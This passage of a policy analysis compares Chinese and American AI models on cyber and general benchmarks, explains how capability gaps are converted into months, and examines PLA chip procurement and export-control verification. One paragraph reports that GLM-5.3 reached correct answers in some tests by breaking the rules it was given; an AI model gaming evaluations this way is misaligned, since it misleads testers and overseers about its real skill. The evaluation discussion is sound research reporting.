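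Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) joined CAISI to test Kimi K3 a week after its July release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2. But K3 did not reach the most serious stage, running any code the attacker chooses, in any of the 41 tasks. The best American models reached it in 20 tasks on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten tries. The network had no active defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty.

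The newest Chinese model on NIST's list of CAISI evaluations is Zhipu's GLM-5.3, released on August 14. According to an Anthropic study, CAISI found it more capable at cyber tasks than any earlier model with published weights (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). In Anthropic's own exploit tests, GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April because of its hacking ability (Abdullahi, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, 2026). Anthropic is a rival of Zhipu, but other testers also found a big improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute measured GLM-5.3's ability to write exploits at more than double GLM-5.2's (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). The security firm Irregular saw it complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, a record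 for an openly available model, though it still trailed the leading models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

Private rankings are more recent. On October 26 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro fourth in the world on its general index, three points below the best American model. It placed a DeepSeek model second overall on a cybersecurity test, according to *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026). The general ranking predates Claude Fable 5.2, so the gap may have widened again.

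### Turning scores into months

CAISI combines its benchmarks with a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer finds the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI then rescales ability so that each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

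To express this in months, CAISI plots ability against release date and draws one line through the successive best American models and another through the Chinese ones. The gap is the horizontal distance between the lines. A simpler way is to find an older American model with about the same ability as the Chinese one and count the months between their releases. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

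If GPT-5 is also at about 800 points, the best American models gained 460 points in those eight months, or 58 a month. CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a margin of 28 points either way, or about half a month at that rate. But the conversion from points to months depends on how fast American models are improving. If they had gained points twice as fast, the same 460-point gap would have equaled four months. The gap in months can therefore shrink without Chinese models getting closer in ability.

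| Tester | Tasks | Chinese model | Closest earlier US model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | Not a single model | 6 to 7 months |

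The British figures come from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares models with published weights to closed ones. It found gaps of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, so the lag seems to have narrowed. The Epoch AI figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Both studies would miss a strong Chinese model whose developer kept the weights private.

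UK AISI warned that its four-month figure did not indicate how soon anyone would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made unusually large jumps in April. In June, GLM-5.2 equaled a model from February, but by then Mythos Preview was scoring more than twice as high on ExploitBench. In August, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 nearly caught up with it in Anthropic's tests.

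### The same model, ahead or half a year behind

Estimates of GLM-5.3's lag range from none to half a year. In Zhipu's launch figures, it scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software flaws, compared with 83.8 percent for Anthropic's Mythos 5, a June model, according to ChinaTechNews's *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). On ExploitBench, Zhipu's figures showed Mythos 5 ahead by 78.0 percent to 54.4, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. Finding and reproducing a flaw takes different skills from turning it into a working attack, which probably matters more to an official worried about cyberattacks.

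Measuring the gap in percent makes the choice of tests matter even more. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the news company, put the Chinese shortfall at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 percent. In CAISI's scores for V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, the gap varies widely with the tests compared. V4 Pro's average is 2 percent below GPT-5.5's on the three mathematics tests, where both models score near the top, but 46 percent below on the hacking puzzles, PortBench and a test of abstract reasoning.

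Developers can also train their models to score highly on well-known tests. DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro was about as good as American models that were two months old, rather than eight. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and V4 Pro did badly on the two whose tasks aren't public. Its odds of success were about two-thirds of GPT-5.5's on the public software test, but less than a quarter on the private PortBench.

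V4 Pro scored 74 percent on the public test and 44 percent on PortBench, a gap that looks like the result of training aimed at benchmarks. GPT-5.4 mini has nearly the same gap, with scores of 73 and 41 percent, so OpenAI could have trained for benchmarks too, PortBench could be harder for cheaper models from any country, or both. DeepSeek may also just have reported the tests on which its model did well.

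The size of the American lead also depends on which American model counts as the best. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 was 19 points behind GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, and 36 behind Mythos Preview, which only selected organizations could use. CAISI also tested versions of both American models that weren't available to the public and had some safeguards switched off. A comparison with Anthropic's unreleased November model would make the American lead longer, but Chinese laboratories also have unreleased models, and outsiders can't test any of these.

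Differences in test setup change scores by smaller amounts. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's July assessment and 24 percent in the joint test with the British. Its mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10 percent without a prompt that Zhipu recommends. UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimates models with published weights because it didn't try to get the best possible performance from them. Zhipu counted anything GLM-5.3 achieved in any of three rounds of ExploitBench, which favors the model.

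A correct answer may not show the skill a tester meant to measure. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that in some of Irregular's tests the model reached correct answers by breaking the rules it had been given. A real attacker wouldn't care whether the model broke those rules, but the score then overstates the model's skill at the intended task.

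### A better score without a bigger model

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a developer used more chips. GLM-5.3 came out two months after GLM-5.2 and is better at writing exploits, but both use the same base model, according to SemiAnalysis (2026). Zhipu therefore didn't pretrain a new one, and the improvement must have come from later training or from how the model runs.

Later stages of training, particularly reinforcement learning, also require chips. But Zhipu reports that better software made its reinforcement learning more than 2.3 times as fast, which for that stage is like having 2.3 times as many chips. An analyst couldn't tell from test scores alone whether a gain came from such software or from a delivery of H200s.

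DeepSeek's 2025 models followed a similar pattern. Between R1's January and May versions, the share of CAISI's software repair tasks it solved rose from 25 to 45 percent, while its score on a broad knowledge test rose only from 87.5 to 89 percent. Skills such as hacking and programming can evidently improve a lot in a few months through training that adds little general knowledge. That makes these skills, which officials worry about most, a poor measure of how much computing power went into pretraining.

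Distillation also makes the test results harder to interpret. After GLM-5.2 came out, some outside researchers suggested that Zhipu had trained it partly on the outputs of American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason for K3's weakness at exploits. If American models refuse to write exploits for most users, their outputs would contain few good examples to copy. Nobody has shown that this is the cause, and a shortage of chips for reinforcement learning could produce the same weakness.

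### What a download hides

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on H200s and two kinds of Blackwell chip in a cloud data center. That is a sensible way to test what the model can do, but it doesn't measure how many copies Zhipu can run on its own chips. Zhipu was rationing subscriptions in January.

The number of copies matters for a model such as K3, which completed the simulated network attack in only one out of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10 percent and the attempts are independent, it would have a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts.

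UK AISI estimated that one attempt with GLM-5.2, using 100 million tokens, cost $46, enough to rent an H200 for eleven and a half hours at about $4 an hour. If Zhipu's price reflects its costs, Chinese companies could run nearly 1,600 attempts a day on 757 H200s, the most a foreign data center can supply to them without a license. More attempts wouldn't help GLM-5.2 much on this network, because it stalled at around step 11. They would be valuable for a model that sometimes succeeds, such as K3, although K3 is larger and probably costs more to run.

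The same study priced an attempt with DeepSeek V4 Pro at $1.19. A low price suggests that a developer uses its chips efficiently, but the company may also be selling below cost to win customers. The price also doesn't show whether the company has enough chips to serve every willing customer.

Testers could measure most of what a chip adds to inference fairly directly, by running the same Chinese model on H20s, H200s and Huawei's Ascends and counting how many tasks each chip completes in an hour. They wouldn't need the developer's cooperation. CAISI's published evaluations don't include this comparison.

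### What it would take to credit the chips

The effect of chips on training is harder to test, because testers can't rerun a developer's past with different hardware. Knowing how many FLOP each model took to train would help. At the rates Ho and colleagues estimated, eight months of progress at the frontier is worth about as much as a ninefold increase in training FLOP. So if computing power alone explained V4 Pro's eight-month lag, the best American training runs would have used about nine times as many FLOP as V4 Pro's. A ratio of nine would be consistent with that explanation but wouldn't prove it, and a much smaller ratio would point to methods or data.

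Developers have published only some of these figures. DeepSeek published V3's chip-hours, and Meta published Llama's FLOP. Anthropic has given only an upper limit, and only for most of its 2026 models. NVIDIA's published description of GLM-5.2 lists the amount of training text as undisclosed, so the standard formula for training FLOP can't be applied to that model.

Better evidence would come from models that differ in little besides the computing power used to train them. A developer would train two or more models with the same methods and the same kind of data, one on perhaps four times as many FLOP, and CAISI would run all its cyber tests on each. Ho and colleagues did roughly this with the Llama families to estimate general capability. None of CAISI's published evaluations does it for a Chinese model or for hacking. An American laboratory could run the experiment without involving China,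 and the result would probably apply reasonably well to Chinese models, since Chinese and American developers use similar methods.

NIST's center, called CAISSI in its latest notices, has published draft advice on measuring "uplift" and is taking comments until February 22, 2027. In AI testing, uplift usually means how much better people do a task with a model than without it. Good uplift studies would help officials judge whether a better model makes it easier to carry out a cyberattack or develop a weapon. Officials would still need separate evidence that the chips led to the better model.

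The remaining possibility is to test one developer's models before and after its supply of chips changes. The 2025 halt in H20 sales was a poor opportunity for this because stockpiles limited its effect on supply. The November 2026 rule on rented chips may be a better one. CAISI and UK AISI already have scores for Kimi K3, which Moonshot reportedly developed with the help of Nvidia chips abroad. They could give K4 the same tests with the same token budgets. To interpret the result, they would need to know which chips Moonshot used for K4 and how much of K4's training it had finished before the rule took effect. They would also have to allow for improvements in methods since K3.

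## Evidence on military use

CAISI's tests measure what Chinese models can do, but not whether China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), run them or on whose chips. Much of the public evidence on those questions comes from the PLA's procurement notices, which it posted online to attract bids from companies that had not sold to the military before. The notices are often specific, but they are much better evidence of what PLA units wanted than of what they got.

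### What PLA units asked for

The largest study is *China's Military AI Wish List*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 requests from 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to select the requests from a larger collection, translated them with the model, and read a large subset themselves. They defined "AI-related" broadly, including virtual reality, autonomous vehicles and data collection as well as language models.

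For command, PLA units wanted software that would predict unrest from news and social media and a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once. They also wanted help finding ships, submarines and satellites for targeting. One request for base security listed over 1,000 cameras and 250 drones, and another specified storage for five million faces. A unit that wanted deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) asked for a library of source material in at least ten languages. Another wanted portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet.

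Most of the requests had small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues found none for a major weapons system. They take this as a sign that the military is trying out many ideas quickly, which seems right.

DeepSeek's models appeared more and more often during 2025. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe a unit that wanted a DeepSeek model for translation, writing documents, analyzing flight paths and comparing images. Other units wanted DeepSeek to help direct groups of unmanned vehicles, to support "psychological attack" systems, and to carry out "intelligent penetration" on a practice network for hackers.

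### How often the buyers named Nvidia

WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the best counts. WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese companies, analyzed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and found over 540 in which the buyer named a particular AI chip. Reuters did a smaller review in October 2025, which TechCentral republished as *How Beijing's army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare*. In November 2026, Reuters reviewed 26 records from that year, in a report AsiaOne published as *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*.

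| Study | Material | Period | Chips and models named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probasco and colleagues | Over 9,000 requests | 2023–2024 | Nvidia, AMD and DeepSeek appear; no counts |
| McFaul and Bresnick | Thousands of documents | 2023–2026 | Hundreds of requests for advanced US-designed AI hardware |
| WireScreen | Over 3,800 records | 2019–2025 | A100 in 177, A800 in 70, H100 in 58, H800 in 17 |
| Reuters, 2025 | Hundreds of papers, patents and tenders | Mostly 2023–2025 | DeepSeek in 12 tenders, Qwen in 1; A100 in 35 patent filings, Huawei's Ascend in 15 |
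| Reuters, 2026 | 26 procurement and corporate records | 2026 | H200, A100 and A800, bought or rented |

Most of the orders described in detail are small. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s to use with DeepSeek and Qwen models in research on how objects appear on radar and heat sensors. Repeating DeepSeek-V3's training run on that many chips would take more than 16 years, so the laboratory must have meant to run or adapt existing models.

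In the largest contract WireScreen found, the National University of Defense Technology, which has been on the US Entity List since 2015, awarded about $55 million for a cluster of 474 servers. If all that money had gone to H200s at the $27,000 each that buyers reportedly paid in 2026, it would have bought about 2,000 chips, roughly as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. Unless the university bought cheaper chips, the real number was probably lower, because the price also had to cover servers and networking.

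Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on missiles and military aircraft, bought two H200 chips in October 2026 from a little-known supplier. It paid 874,700 yuan in total, or more than $60,000 a chip. That was over twice the reported price for licensed buyers, though the total may have included other equipment. John Costello, who wrote WireScreen's study, calls this "friction". He found that export controls led to failed tenders, shortages and higher costs, but that military buyers kept finding suppliers.

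### What a tender doesn't prove

A request in these documents doesn't show that anything was delivered. Probasco and colleagues say their documents don't reveal whether the projects produced anything that worked, and McFaul and Bresnick say theirs can't establish the scale on which the PLA uses American chips. Counts of the records also have to be interpreted carefully, because one purchase can leave several. A unit may announce that it intends to buy something, invite bids, fail to get enough of them and try again. A single record can also cover two chips or a whole cluster.

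Buyers don't always say what the equipment is for, and military institutions also do civilian work. Northwestern Polytechnical, for example, bought its two H200s for its management school. The date of a tender also doesn't show when the chips left the United States. Some of the A100 records may predate the October 2022 ban, and Reuters could not determine whether the chips in its 2025 review came from old stocks.

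These studies can also understate the military's use of American chips. They all leave out classified purchases, which presumably include those for the most sensitive programs. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) found that buyers often had American chips installed in servers from Chinese brands, so a purchase that looks domestic may include them. Outsiders also can't check CSET's reading of the requests, because the documents are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues withheld the references.

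### Which uses would H200s change?

The table sorts military uses by how much computing they need. The amounts are rough calculations, and the last column is inferred because no public record shows what the PLA's working systems run on.

| Use | Rough computing need | Would a supply of H200s change what the PLA can do? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing targets on a drone | Eight hours of training on eight A100s; a small processor on board | No |
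| Analyzing images | One H20 for 50 million images a day | Hardly, unless a large model describes each image |
| War games and planning | One eight-chip server to run a large model | Little directly; perhaps through better commercial models |
| Large-scale cyber operations | About 11.5 H200-hours for each attempt on a network | Possibly, because the number of attempts matters |
| Weapons simulation | From a few dozen chips to a national supercomputer | Faster work for some laboratories, probably no new ability |

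**Drones.** If a vehicle-recognition model takes 100 billion operations to process an image, training it on a million images, 100 times each, would take about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, because training requires about three times as much calculation per image as running the model. Eight A100s at 40 percent of their peak speed would finish in a little over eight hours. The PLA Rocket Force's engineering university said in a 2025 patent filing that it had used A100s to train a model of roughly this kind to find targets in satellite or aerial images. The processor aboard the drone matters more than the training chips, and an H200 is unsuitable for that role because it draws up to 700 watts.

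At the same 100 billion operations per image, a single H20 could process about 50 million images a day. Checking every frame from 1,000 security cameras would take about 42 H20s. The PLA already has access to that much computing power and is more likely to be short of good satellites and labeled images. Using a large language model with 70 billion parameters to describe what is happening in each image would take about 1,500 times as much calculation, assuming the model converts the image into 1,000 tokens and writes 100 more about it. H200s would help with that, but a sensible designer would use the small model to select the few images worth describing.

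Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said in 2025 that their DeepSeek-based planning system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters couldn't verify this. If the model wrote even 500 tokens on each scenario, it would have to produce over 100,000 tokens a second. DeepSeek has reported about 14,800 tokens a second from each of its eight-chip servers, so the job would take about seven servers. A university could rent that many, but the model may instead have set up an ordinary simulation program that assessed the scenarios on much cheaper hardware. How well such a system plans would depend mostly on how closely the simulation resembles a real war.

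Adapting a model to military documents doesn't take much computing power either. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on a further billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Eight H200s could do that computation in 37 hours, and eight H20s could do it in ten days. In 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school rented servers, each with eight H200s, for seven months for this kind of training and for reinforcement learning.

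**Cyber operations** are the strongest case for the view that H200s matter. At UK AISI's price for an attempt with GLM-5.2, sixteen H200s could make about 33 attempts a day on a network like the one in its test, and 10,000 could make nearly 21,000. A military could spread those attempts across thousands of networks, though it would not attack a single network that often if it hoped to stay hidden. Ascends can also run trained models, so the PLA could probably assemble this capacity from Chinese chips if the government gave it priority, but that would take chips from companies that already have too few.

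Some cyber work needs no AI. In January 2024, a unit of the PLA's Cyberspace Force asked for servers with A100-class chips that could run hashcat, a popular password-cracking program. Gaming cards also crack passwords well, so export limits would do little to stop this work, as with codebreaking in the 1990s.

**Weapons simulation** depends heavily on 64-bit arithmetic. The H200 is about 67 times as fast as the H20 at this, according to published specifications, which is a far larger gap than the difference in their TPP. But China is widely believed to have at least two exascale supercomputers built with its own processors, and matching the peak speed of one would take about 15,000 H200s. A weapons program with time on those machines would therefore gain little from H200s, though an engineering group without access might gain more. In April 2026, an institute at Northwestern Polytechnical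 spent 375,000 yuan on computing time with at least 24 A100s for structural and airflow simulations, which H200s would have finished sooner.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls* cites a New York Times report that WireScreen's records show units seeking Nvidia chips, including some that work on nuclear explosive simulations. This supports BIS's 2022 concern about who wants the chips. The report doesn't show whether those units could have run the same simulations on Chinese machines.

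### Can China's civilian and military AI be separated?

Gregory Allen, who helped develop AI weapons at the Pentagon, warned in an interview that American chips reaching China could threaten US military superiority (Martin and Al-Waheidi, 2026, *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert*). Allen and IAPS base their argument on the premises that nobody can separate China's commercial AI from its military AI and that nobody can verify what chips in China are doing.

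The first premise is plainly right for models. Once DeepSeek or Alibaba publishes a model's weights, a PLA unit can download them without asking the company, and no condition on a chip license can prevent it. But the PLA can download American models too. The laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s specified "DeepSeek-70B", which is almost certainly a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. Meta did most of the computation behind that model and then released the weights, so export controls on chips wouldn't have kept China from benefiting from that computation.

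Military and civilian uses of chips are easier to separate in principle, since each chip sits in a building that somebody owns, but Chinese data centers do rent to the military. The PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force signed a contract worth about $2.8 million for computing time from Paratera, a commercial computing company. At $4 per chip per hour, that would pay for about 80 H200s for a year. Northwestern Polytechnical University signed five such rental contracts with Chinese companies in 2026. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a study for the research group C4ADS, also lists purchases by universities as one of three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users.

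The PLA's suppliers are less mixed than "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of combining the military and civilian sectors, might suggest. In an earlier study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), CSET analyzed 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards and found 1,560 different winners, only 338 of which won more than one contract. Of the top fifteen, eleven were state-owned companies or research institutions with defense ties. So the average Chinese AI company is not an arm of the military. Exporters still risk supplying the military, however, because a military buyer needs only one willing reseller.

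McFaul and Bresnick also conclude from the tenders that slowing China's best commercial AI developers will slow the PLA, because the PLA uses commercial models and those developers trained theirs on American chips. They are right about the direction of the effect, but its size is uncertain. By the earlier estimates, H200 sales up to BIS's full cap would bring Chinese models forward by between less than two months and a little over eight months.

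It isn't clear that most military users would notice if a better model arrived five months sooner. The sixteen H100s had enough memory to hold the full R1, which DeepSeek had published four months before, yet the laboratory named two much smaller models. It may have wanted to retrain them, or they may have been good enough. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reviewed 59 articles by Chinese officers and engineers from 2020 to 2022, and many of the writers thought the PLA was behind the US military in both developing AI and getting it into use. Having a model five months sooner doesn't help much if it takes three years to connect it to a ship's sensors. Hackers, however, could use a better model the day it comes out.

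### Does the PLA need American chips?

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk. The procurement records contradict this, at least for laboratories, data centers and cyber units. He may still be right about weapons in the field, where a hidden flaw or a lack of spare parts could be fatal.

Nvidia's spokesman John Rizzo told Reuters in 2025 that China "has more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications". This is probably true in terms of quantity. If each of the 540 records that named a chip represented sixteen chips, the total would be about 8,600, less than 1 percent of the Chinese-made computing power in ChinaTalk's count. A few purchases were far larger than sixteen chips, many were smaller, and secret programs would add to the total, but the PLA's actual demand would have to be many times this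 estimate to strain the national supply.

Yet PLA units keep requesting Nvidia chips. They may prefer chips whose software their engineers already know, as DeepSeek's engineers evidently did. Zhu Qichao, a PLA colonel who runs a research center at the National University of Defense Technology, told Reuters that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree". He had no reason to exaggerate the harm. The congressional US-China Economic and Security Review Commission also found that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips still trail American ones, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026).

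The prices are evidence that the PLA can't simply take the chips it needs. If Beijing gave military research priority in the national supply, a missile university wouldn't be paying double for two H200s through an obscure dealer. More chips in the country would probably make it easier for buyers like this to get them, even if the government could in theory have supplied them all along.

There are signs that the PLA is shifting toward Chinese hardware. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, analyzed several hundred PLA tenders over six months of 2025 and found that the military was increasingly using contractors who claim to rely only on domestic chips. Reuters couldn't confirm this, and Costello's finding about American chips inside Chinese-brand servers casts doubt on some of those claims.

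Rizzo also dismissed the known cases, saying that "recycling small quantities of old, second-hand products doesn't enable anything new". This description fits sixteen H100s fairly well, but not a cluster of 474 servers or H200s that a university bought in October 2026. Huang has since conceded part of the point, telling senators on December 3, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

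### What inspectors and software can check

Janet Egan of CNAS calls preventing military use of the chips "virtually impossible" in *Selling H200s to China Erodes Main U.S. Advantage* (2026). IAPS calls verifying end use in China "nearly impossible". Whether they are right depends on what an exporter wants to verify.

A chip's location is the easiest thing to check. A trusted server can send the chip a coded message and time the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds can't be more than 500 kilometers away, which rules out China. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia has deployed a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. Timing replies could expose a chip that had been moved from Malaysia to Shanghai, or at least one that had stopped responding. It would be far less useful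 for an H200 sold legally in China, because an error of one millisecond in the round trip amounts to 100 kilometers, and the method therefore can't distinguish Alibaba's data center from a military laboratory in the same city.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 proposed ways of monitoring or controlling chips by how close they are to working. Several are usable now:

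- Cloud companies already record which customer used how many chips, and for how long.
- Software can recognize AI training from a job's power use and network traffic. It was right 95 percent of the time in tests where nobody was trying to fool it.
- Electricity meters can reveal a large cluster, though not whether it is training an AI model or forecasting the weather.

A tamper-resistant counter inside the chip that reliably logs its operations is further off. The H100 already has performance counters, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that developing a reliable counter would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had one.

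All of these measure activity rather than purpose. A navy training a model to recognize warships and a port company training one to recognize cargo ships would draw the same power and perform the same operations. To tell them apart, an inspector would need to see the data or the finished model, which either customer would have good reasons to withhold. Chinese companies also hold the cloud records, and American officials can visit a site in China only with the Chinese government's agreement. IAPS and Egan are therefore right about end use for chips inside China.

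Checking who the customer is would be much easier, and would catch more buyers than one might expect. Northwestern Polytechnical rented its H200s under its own name, although it has been on the Entity List since 2001. Any cloud company that compared its customers with the list would have found it. A careful buyer could use a front company, but many buyers in these studies were not careful. Reuters learned of the two H200s from a notice on the university's website.
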